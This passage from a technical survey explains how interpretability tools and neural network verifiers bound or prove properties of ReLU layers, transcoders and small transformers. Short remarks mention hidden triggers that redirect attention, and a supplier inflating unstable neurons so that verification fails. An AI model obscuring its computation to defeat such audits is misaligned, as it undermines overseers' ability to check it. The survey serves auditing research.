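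Golden froze the gates, the attention weights and the normalization of whole models, then used standard software to compute one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. This held for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Golden reports further demonstrations on Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. Ordinary derivatives, computed without freezing, gave results far from the model's output. For an eight-token prompt, the calculation with freezing took about ten seconds on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B.

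The tiny error shows that the software works, but it is little evidence that the matrices explain anything, because many matrices map any given nonzero input vector to the same output. Even the rule "freeze part of the product" leaves a choice of which part to freeze. For example, a SwiGLU neuron that computes SiLU(x)·y outputs 1.462 at (1, 2). Freezing SiLU(x) gives the map 0.731·y, so the whole output seems to come from y. Freezing y and the sigmoid instead gives 1.462·x, which is also exact at that point but makes the whole output seem to come from x.

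Golden's better evidence is that most of the matrices have only a few important directions, which often correspond to sensible words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B decode to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". In a pilot test, Golden computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied it partway through the model on other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. So the matrices carry information the model can use, at least in the one example shown for each of three models.

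Golden says that each matrix is accurate only at its own input, and argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are separate tokens rather than a continuous range. That is a fair point about explaining a given answer, but it doesn't help with coverage, since every new prompt needs a new matrix. A ReLU layer's local map, by contrast, comes with inequalities that define where it holds.

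### Transcoders and their error

A transcoder is a wider, sparser MLP layer trained to approximate the original layer. If its units are ReLUs, it has exact local maps and flat borders even when the original layer has neither.

The standard transcoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 ReLU units and 768 inputs. The counting formula allows about 2^4924 regions, compared with 2^2487 for an OPT-125M layer with the same number of inputs. Listing every region is therefore even less feasible, but each row of the list is simpler because few units are on at a time. Transcoders for Gemma use JumpReLU, which outputs zero until a unit's sum passes a learned threshold and then outputs the sum itself. Those for Llama keep only the units with the largest sums. Both kinds are still affine in each region, though their outputs can jump at the borders.

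All of this is exact for the transcoder, but the transcoder only approximates the layer. Barez and colleagues discuss the accuracy of cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to the outputs of later MLP layers as well as their own. When researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that this figure comes from a relatively small model and short texts, so it may not carry over to larger models. Training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 H100 GPU-hours.

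Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how transcoders and sparse autoencoders respond to small changes in a text. They paraphrased sentences, recorded the vectors the paraphrases produced at one chosen word, and drew a box around them. They then searched the box for the point that most changed the replacement network's 20 strongest features. The table shows the overlap between the sets of strongest features before and after this change for transcoders, averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 1 means the sets are identical.

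| Model | One synonym | All earlier content words swapped | Full rephrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.54 means about 14 of the 20 features remain, and 0.31 means nine or ten. An auditor who relied on the strongest features could therefore miss a warning sign after a harmless-looking change.

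However, the search covers every point in the box, including points that may not correspond to any sentence. In their main example, a request to "culture a sample" activates biological features in a sparse autoencoder, and the search finds a point where these features drop out of the top eight. Ladner and Althoff don't give a sentence that leads to that point. The features may also change because the model itself responds differently. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, so even a perfectly faithful replacement network would sometimes have to change its features.

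Their formal result avoids this ambiguity because it compares the replacement directly with the layer. They prove that, for every input vector in a box, no entry of the transcoder's output differs from the layer's by more than δ. The proof works on GPT-2's GELU layers because it encloses each curve between straight lines. They also search for large errors, and the largest one found is a lower limit on δ. In GPT-2, the proven bound was substantial in every layer and larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. Both the bound and the errors found by the search grew in later layers, so loose proofs can't fully explain the growth.

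An auditor needs a proved δ to transfer a property from the transcoder to the layer. This δ has to be small because errors in separate entries can add up. With 768 entries and δ = 1, the error along a direction of length 1 can be as large as √768, or about 28. If the property holds for the transcoder by a smaller margin than that, the proof doesn't carry over to the layer.

Better training can reduce the gap. Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on its worst-case error, which lowered the proved bound by about 90%. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, and reconstruction of ordinary text became slightly worse. But even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest throughout a box. Ladner and Althoff didn't report the same experiment for a transcoder, which must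 approximate a harder function.

### From one layer to the whole model

Normalization causes a problem even in a model with ReLU layers. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For (3, 4), the divisor is 3.54 and the result is (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the vector also doubles the divisor, so (6, 8) gives the same result. A map with the divisor frozen at 3.54 would instead send (6, 8) to (1.70, 2.26). The ordinary derivative fails even at (3, 4), where multiplying it by the vector gives zero because scaling the vector doesn't change the output.

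Attention adds weights that depend on the whole text. Golden's method freezes these weights, as do the methods that Barez and colleagues describe for tracing a model's computation through cross-layer transcoders. The transcoder methods also store the normalization divisors and add a correction to each layer for the transcoder's error. The result matches the model exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because of the corrections. Because these methods take the attention weights as given, they can't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another. If a hidden trigger works by redirecting attention, an auditor would need that explanation most.

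*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaces some attention layers with linear maps to make models faster. It derives an upper bound on the error and uses that bound to choose which layers to replace. The maps minimise the mean squared error, not the worst-case error.

Ladner and Althoff propose checking one block at a time to get a worst-case guarantee for a whole model, where a block is an attention layer and the MLP layer after it. The proved set of outputs from each block must fit inside the box of inputs assumed for the next. Their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2 in the sparse autoencoder experiments. Larger boxes make the proofs much weaker. For the original autoencoder at that layer, the median proved error rose from 11 to 320 when each entry could vary by 0.1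 instead of 0.01.

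## Proving a property over all regions

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a chosen set, including inputs in regions that contain no data. Like the table of regions, it relies on the fact that the network is affine once we know which neurons are on, but it rarely has to examine regions one at a time.

### Queries and answers

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, define a verification query as a network with a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. For example, the input condition could allow all images that differ from a given photograph of a cat by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the output condition could be that the network still recognises a cat. The verifier returns "proved", "refuted" with a counterexample,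 or "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse.

We used two rows of the table of regions to prove that f never exceeds 1 on the unit square, but a verifier starts with only the weights. The simplest way to bound f from the weights is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each number in the network. On the square, x and y range from 0 to 1, and x + y − 1 ranges from −1 to 1. After the ReLUs, all three neurons range from 0 to 1, so f is at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. This bound is too loose because it combines x = y = 1 with an output of 0 from the third neuron, which outputs 1 at that point.

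The ranges do show that the sums for the x and y neurons are never negative on the square. These neurons are stable, so the verifier can remove their ReLUs. The third neuron is unstable, meaning that it is on for some inputs in the set and off for others. The verifier can split the query into two cases:

- If the neuron is off, x + y is at most 1 and f = x + y, so f is at most 1.
- If the neuron is on, f = x + y − (x + y − 1) = 1.

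Two cases replace the seven rows of the table, and the verifier never needs to know that the other five regions exist.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

Intervals ignore the fact that neurons share inputs. A linear relaxation keeps some of this information by enclosing each unstable neuron between straight lines. If the neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output a satisfies

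a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of a against z, these inequalities form a triangle. The two lower sides are the ReLU, and the upper side joins the ReLU's endpoints at z = l and z = u. The gap between the upper side and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it is −l·u/(u − l), so a narrower range from l to u gives a smaller triangle.

To keep the calculation simple, a verifier can replace the two lower sides with one line, a ≥ α·z, where α is any number between 0 and 1. On the unit square f = x + y − a, so

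f ≤ x + y − α·(x + y − 1)

The right-hand side is at most 2 − α. With α = 0 we get the interval bound of 2 again, but with α = 1 we get 1, which proves the claim without splitting anything.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until it has a linear function of the inputs. It can then use the coefficients to compute the function's largest value over a box of inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how that year's winner, α,β-CROWN, runs this calculation on a GPU and adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent. The α in its name refers to these slopes.

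### Splitting when the lines are too loose

An auditor might also want to prove that f is never below x on the square, as we would expect of an OR gate. Here the relaxation fails, and the verifier needs branch and bound:

1. **Bound.** On the square, f − x = y − a. The upper side of the triangle is a ≤ (x + y)/2, so f − x is at least (y − x)/2. This can be as low as −0.5, at (1, 0).
2. **Check the suspect.** At (1, 0), the real network gives f = 1, so f − x = 0. The point is a false alarm.
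3. **Split.** With the third neuron off, f − x = y. With it on, f − x = 1 − x. Neither is negative on the square, so the property holds.

If a bound is still too loose after a split, the verifier splits that case again on another unstable neuron. It stops when it has proved the property in every case or found a real counterexample.

Proving the upper limit on f needed no split because the third neuron lowers f, moving it away from a violation. As we saw with the tropical form, a linear program can handle neurons like this.

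A verifier must also make use of the inequality that each split adds. When the third neuron is off, f = x + y, which would reach 2 if we forgot that x + y is at most 1. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a multiplier that brings this condition back into the bound. Because x + y − 1 is zero or less in this case,

f ≤ x + y − β·(x + y − 1)

for any β that is zero or more. Setting β = 1 gives f ≤ 1.

When a verifier proves the property for one case, the proof covers every region consistent with the splits so far, whether the remaining neurons are active or inactive. In an extreme example, a layer computes ReLU(x_i) for 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the outputs are summed. All 100 neurons are unstable and the layer has 2^100 regions, but interval arithmetic proves in one pass that the sum never exceeds 100.

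### Exact encodings and Reluplex

Another approach gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming, which Serra and colleagues used to count regions, adds a variable δ to each unstable neuron, with δ = 1 for on and δ = 0 for off:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·δ and a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

These constraints force a to equal z when δ is 1 and to equal zero when δ is 0. Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again, so the solver usually starts with that and then branches on δ. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks, after tightening l and u with its own bounds.

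Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and treats a neuron's sum and its output as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. Suppose we use it to look for a point on the unit square where f is at least 1.5. It might begin with x = y = 1 and a = 0, which gives f = 2 but is inconsistent, because the third neuron's sum is 1 and so a should be 1 too. Raising a to 1 or lowering the sum to 0 would fix this, but either change reduces f to 1. When such repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits on the neuron, and here both cases are impossible. Postponing splits often makes them unnecessary. Marabou, its successor, also combines linear reasoning with splitting.

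Katz and colleagues also proved that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) includes a benchmark that turns hard problems of this kind, random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, into networks with one hidden layer. Four verifiers still solved all 100 puzzles, with about 100 seconds for each.

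### Choosing splits and remembering dead ends

The choice of neuron to split can change the amount of work enormously. Swisa and Katz (2025) give a small example in *Learning to Split*, −ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − y), with x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 1. The verifier must determine whether the output can be −0.5 or lower. If it first assumes that the neuron for 2x is off, then x is at most 0, the other neuron must be off too, and the output is 0, so that case is finished. Splitting on the neuron for x − y first would finish neither case.

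Most verifiers choose splits by a fixed rule, such as preferring neurons whose range is balanced around zero. Swisa and Katz instead used reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose splits in Marabou. The agent first imitated existing rules and then explored. The penalty for each split was the number of later splits beneath it, divided by the maximum possible. Training took about two hours and used roughly 5% of the queries. On the rest, the agent cut average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the comparison. Learning to split helps most when someone has many queries about one network, as an auditor would.

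The order in which a verifier visits the cases also affects its speed, especially when the property is false. Oliva, a program by Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, first visits the cases whose bounds suggest the worst violations. In their illustration, it finds a counterexample after five cases instead of seven. In tests on 690 image-classification queries, it was up to 80 times as fast as existing methods. The gains are smaller when no counterexample exists, because Oliva still has to prove the property in every case.

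NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a case leads to a contradiction, it identifies which on and off choices caused it and records a rule against that combination. For example, if no counterexample can have neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, the verifier can skip that combination everywhere else in the search. α,β-CROWN similarly turns finished cases into extra inequalities that tighten later bounds. Its 2025 version added a method that removes parts of the input set already known to be safe. Kaulen and colleagues report that this more than halved the running time on queries about the stability of neural controllers.

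### A collision-avoidance system

The best-known early success is with ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers describing two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

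Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 queries. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three verifiers solved all 186, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

The single-layer formula gives about 20 billion regions for 300 neurons with five inputs, and Hanin and Rolnick's results suggest a similar number for a typical deep network of this size. α,β-CROWN took only about two seconds for each of the first ten queries.

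These networks suit verification because their inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, and engineers can say in advance what the right advice is. The counterexamples are also useful, since each is a specific situation that engineers can examine.

### Results in 2026

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

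The results also show how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never branches. It solved 1,551 queries, or 46%.

This table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. The time limits are averages where they vary.

| Networks | Parameters | Time per query | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
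| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

Network size is a poor guide to how hard a query is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 queries change only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The vision transformers are much smaller, but the benchmark's designers removed queries that a simple method could already solve, so the result of 123 out of 200 understates what verifiers can do with such models.

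The sentence classifiers are closest to a single MLP layer. Each has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, which allows about 2 × 10^29 regions over the whole input space. No program could list them all, but α,β-CROWN resolved every query within 20 seconds. It proved 418 properties and refuted 662.

Progress between years is uneven. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 129 queries in 2025 and 160 in 2026. On the vision transformers, it solved 125 and then 123. (The queries may not be identical in both years.)

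### When unstable neurons multiply

In the worst case, each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases. A benchmark called Relusplitter demonstrates the effect by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, on the unit square we can replace ReLU(x) with

ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5

This has the same value everywhere on the square, but it replaces a stable neuron with two unstable ones. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the Relusplitter queries in 2025 and all of a smaller set in 2026. Auditors should still worry about the technique, because a supplier could use it to avoid scrutiny by making a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour.

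Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this has drawbacks. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries. It timed out on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the queries for one network. The most accurate network classified 85% of test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% that it would stay correct under tiny pixel changes.

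The number of unstable neurons in a language model's MLP layer depends on the input set. Fahradyan and colleagues' estimate for Pythia 160M implies roughly 200 switching neurons per layer near a typical input. If a ReLU layer had 200 unstable neurons, splitting on all of them would give 2^200 cases, so the bounds would have to be tight enough to prove the property on almost every branch early in the splitting.

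A query about every vector the layer could receive would be much harder. With the learned rescaling folded into the weights, each vector in OPT-125M has a length of about √768, or 27.7. A neuron is guaranteed to be stable over all vectors of that length only if its bias is at least 27.7 times the length of its weight vector. Probably almost none of the 3,072 neurons meet this condition.

A verification program can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that standard programs need all the weights and relaxation coefficients to fit on one GPU. It adapts methods from large-scale training to spread the work over several GPUs.

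### Input sets that are too small or too loose

A proof covers only the inputs in its query, and these often span too small a range to matter. In one benchmark, a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 queries, but a real robot moves much further. The vision transformer queries allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

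Verifiers can cover much more of the input space when a network has only a few inputs. Another benchmark tests whether a controller stays safe in every state within set limits, for systems with two to six state variables. Three verifiers solved all 12 of its queries. A similarly broad query in hundreds of dimensions would make far too many neurons unstable for verifiers to handle.

Text poses a different problem, because the vectors of sentences don't fill a box. For the sentence classifiers, the benchmark's designers drew a box around the vectors of each sentence's paraphrases, much as Ladner and Althoff did. Some of the 662 counterexamples may therefore not correspond to any text, but a proof over the box still holds for every paraphrase inside it.

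Shrinking the input set doesn't solve this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The heads were indistinguishable within a ball of radius 0.002 around the input, but input sets shaped to fit groups of paraphrases revealed a difference. The choice of input set can therefore matter as much as the choice of verifier.

### Wrong proofs

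A counterexample is easy to check, but when verifiers report a property as proved, they usually give no evidence that another program could check. The α,β-CROWN team therefore built a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. In 2025, all 50 of its properties were false, but the verifiers NeuralSAT and CORA reported 12 and 18 of them, respectively, as proved. In 2026, when the benchmark included some true properties, even α,β-CROWN received a penalty for one wrong result.

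Rounding also causes errors, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round every operation. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could produce different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample that worked on one machine failed on another. They scored the 2025 results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The verifier NNV had no wrong answers under the first scoring and 19 under the second.

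A tolerance can cause a true property to be judged false, but without one, a genuine counterexample near the limit may be rejected. Since 2026, counterexamples that depend on a small output tolerance earn points but can't overturn another verifier's proof. An auditor is safer proving a property with some margin. The claim that f is at most 1 has no margin, because f equals 1 on half of the square, whereas a limit of 1.001 would leave room for rounding.

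An unusually high score may also be a sign that a verifier is faulty. On the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while the next best reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these models, but it was penalised for ten results on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had also removed nearly all the queries with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could score well on it without being caught. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

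### Transformers

The two vision transformers in the competition have only two and three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalization with a simpler kind. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage. Attention is the main difficulty because it multiplies two changing quantities, a query entry q and a key entry k.

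We can bound the product q·k with flat planes. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the product is at most q and also at most k. Earlier work used one plane throughout, which can be very loose. At q = 1 and k = 0, for instance, the first plane gives 1 but the product is 0. Liu and colleagues use the smaller of the two bounds and write it as

min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k)

This turns a problem about attention into one about ReLUs, so existing relaxations apply. The method was tested on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. The property to be proved was that the judgement stays the same when the vectors of chosen words change slightly. For most of the 1,400 queries, the new bounds were more precise than those of the best earlier method, though they took longer to compute.

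In larger language models, proofs so far tend to cover single components. For example, Ladner and Althoff bound the difference between a GPT-2 layer and its transcoder, but only in small boxes. ZonoGPT (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) aims to cover large GPT models as a whole.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model to make a proof possible. It replaces a GPT-2 mechanism that handles quotation marks with a small symbolic program and adjusts the rest of the model under constraints that stop the model from bypassing the replacement. A solver verified that the resulting three-connection circuit matches the intended program on 1,280 fixed prompts, that every connection is necessary, and that the answers stay the same under small continuous changes. The proof applies only to the modified model.

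## Shortening the proof by explaining what the layer computes

Branch and bound works from the weights alone and can have to check an enormous number of cases. Someone who knows how a network works can often replace many cases with one argument. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z whether z is positive or negative, so a proof that uses this identity doesn't have to split on either neuron. A layer with 100 such pairs can have 2^100 activation patterns, but 100 uses of the identity cover them all.

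### Scoring an explanation by the guarantee it gives

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a network into a lower bound on its accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and outputs a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The argument only has to be written once, so a proof's length is mostly the computation the program does on a particular model. A proof is compact if the program takes much less computation than running the model on every input.

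*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the explanation as a second input to the program, alongside the weights. If the explanation doesn't account for part of the model, the program has to assume that this part does as much damage as possible. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. We can score explanations by how high the bound is and how little computation it takes.

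Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, then copies whatever it attends to into the output.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
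| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also avoid going through every triple of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because a model of this kind must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers. The proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force. However, a bound of 95.3% still allows errors on nearly 800,000 sequences. A verifier's proof is stronger because it holds for every input in its set, but that set is usually much smaller.

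### Why small errors ruin a proof

The attention scores in these models come from a product of several matrices. One simple pattern in this product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with that pattern changes little. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the resulting accuracy bound trivial.

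The same thing can happen in an MLP layer. Suppose we approximate each of 512 neurons with an error of at most 0.01 in its contribution to the output. In the worst case, the total error is 5.12. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically no more than about 0.23. To prove the smaller figure for a particular layer, we would need to show that its errors cancel, and there may be no short explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that this problem is common in larger networks, and suggest that arguments about the typical case, rather than the worst case, may avoid it.

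### Addition on a circle

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found enough structure in a ReLU MLP layer to bound its main computation. Their model adds two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It is right on all 3,481 pairs. The model is a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and 128 entries in its residual stream. The researchers fixed the attention weights at ½, so nearly all the interesting computation happens in the MLP.

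The model represents each number as a point on a circle, which suits this kind of addition because angles wrap around. The number a is at the angle k·a, where k is a whole-number multiple of 2π/59. The main model in the study uses the multiples 12, 18, 21 and 22, which are called frequencies.

Suppose that at one frequency a is at 40 degrees and b is at 100 degrees, so a + b is at 140 degrees. Attention averages the two points, which gives a point at 70 degrees, cos 30° (about 0.87) from the centre. The MLP then has to double the angle. If the two angles differ by more than 180 degrees, the average lies on the opposite side of the circle from half their sum, but doubling still gives the right answer because the extra 180 degrees become a full turn.

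The model then scores each possible answer c. At one frequency, the score should be proportional to

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer. Zhong and colleagues had already described this method in 2023 and named it the pizza algorithm. But they confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input, which doesn't explain how the neurons do it.

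### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues found three regularities in the weights:

- **Frequency:** almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and writes to the same frequency in the output.
- **Phase:** each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle, which its input phase φ determines. Its output phase is almost exactly 2φ.
- **Spacing:** the phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread around the whole circle.

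Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, neuron i therefore adds this amount to the score of answer c:

w_i · ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ_i)) · cos(kc + 2φ_i)

We can treat w_i as the width of a rectangle and the rest as its height. Adding up the neurons at one frequency then adds up rectangles under a curve, which is the standard way to approximate an integral. The exact integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

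with φ running from −π to π. To see why, let θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. The ReLU keeps only the half of the circle where cos θ is positive. By symmetry, the integral becomes cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔.

The approximation is good even with few neurons. For a + b = 0 and c = 0, the integral is 0.667. Twelve neurons with evenly spaced phases approximate it as 0.715, and 16 approximate it as 0.693. The real model has over 100 neurons at frequency 12.

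The neurons cover the circle well, but their phases are spaced less regularly than this picture suggests. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. This is hardly more even than random placement, which would also give gaps with a standard deviation close to their mean.

### A bound that covers every pair of numbers

To bound the error without running the model on each input, Yip and colleagues work from the phases and widths alone:

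1. Write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 part is linear, so we can handle it exactly with one table of numbers for a and b. Only the |z|/2 part needs the integral.
2. Compare each rectangle with the curve above it. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance δ from φ_i the rectangle's height is off by at most 2δ.
3. Add up these errors over all the rectangles.
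4. Add an allowance for each neuron whose output phase isn't exactly 2φ_i.

This calculation doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one total covers all 205,379 combinations. The number of operations it takes grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes about 456 million multiplications, a count that grows with the square of the range of numbers.

The table gives the errors as a fraction of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 would be no better than the error from predicting zero.

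| Frequency | True error | Proved bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are all below 1, so the explanation compresses the layer's behaviour. But they are more than ten times the true errors, for the reason Gross and colleagues identified. Some rectangles are too high and others too low, and these errors mostly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no way to prove this with little computation. At frequency 12, imperfect phase doubling accounts for about 0.16 of the bound and the rectangles for the rest.

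The bounds don't prove that the model adds correctly. The model chooses the highest of 59 scores, and an error half the size of a typical score could easily change which one is highest. The calculation also omits some smaller terms, such as the layer's biases and the path that bypasses the MLP. Yip and colleagues leave a bound on the complete scores to future work.

### What the first explanation missed

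The pizza formula works poorly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is near the centre and the score is close to zero for every answer. The real model has less of this problem. Its scores fit the pizza formula with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit), but they fit a simpler formula, without the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, with an R² of 0.98.

Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one. Its contribution to the score is roughly proportional to

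−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term favours the right answer where the main term fails. An auditor who had stopped at the main frequency would have explained most of the layer's computation well but wrongly predicted where the layer is weak.

### How many models fit, and why a list of regions would not show it

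Yip and colleagues trained 151 models with different random starting weights and checked each regularity.

| Test | Models that pass |
| --- | --- |
| Every neuron's input and output frequencies match | 100 of 151 |
| Output phase is close to twice the input phase at every key frequency | 78 of those 100 |
| The gaps between phases have a mean larger than their standard deviation | 54 of those 100 |

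In another 27 models, fewer than ten neurons failed the frequency test. The 100 models that passed the test have 358 model-frequency pairs, and in 295 of these all the measured integration errors were below 0.1. So the account fits most of the models reasonably well, but only about half of the 151 pass both the frequency and phase tests. An auditor would have to repeat the checks for each new model, even one trained in exactly the same way.

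Listing regions would have been a poor way to find this explanation. The counting formula allows about 2^411 regions for 512 neurons and 128 inputs. The 3,481 pairs fall in at most 3,481 of them, so the list would be manageable, and each local map would be exact. But each row would show only which neurons are on and the resulting matrix. It is more useful to know that all the neurons at a frequency follow one rule, "output phase is twice input phase", which produces all the rows. Yip and colleagues found this rule by comparing neurons with each other.

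This success also depended on the task. Addition on a circle is well understood mathematically, and the layer's inputs lie close to a few flat planes, one for each frequency. Yip and colleagues say the work was highly labour-intensive and would need automated tools to be practical elsewhere. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates a related task, the search for circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a behaviour), with provable guarantees. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) builds the guarantee into training instead, for tasks whose inputs and outputs are true or false.

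### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how quickly full explanations become difficult. The Center released a set of tiny trained networks as test cases. The simplest one the paper discusses reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and must give the position of the smaller. It has ten parameters and two ReLU neurons, which it uses once for each number.

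The Center also built a perfect version by hand. After the first number, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). Their difference is x₀, so the second step can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The difference between these is x₁ − x₀, and its sign gives the answer. This network has four activation patterns, but the same formula holds in all of them.

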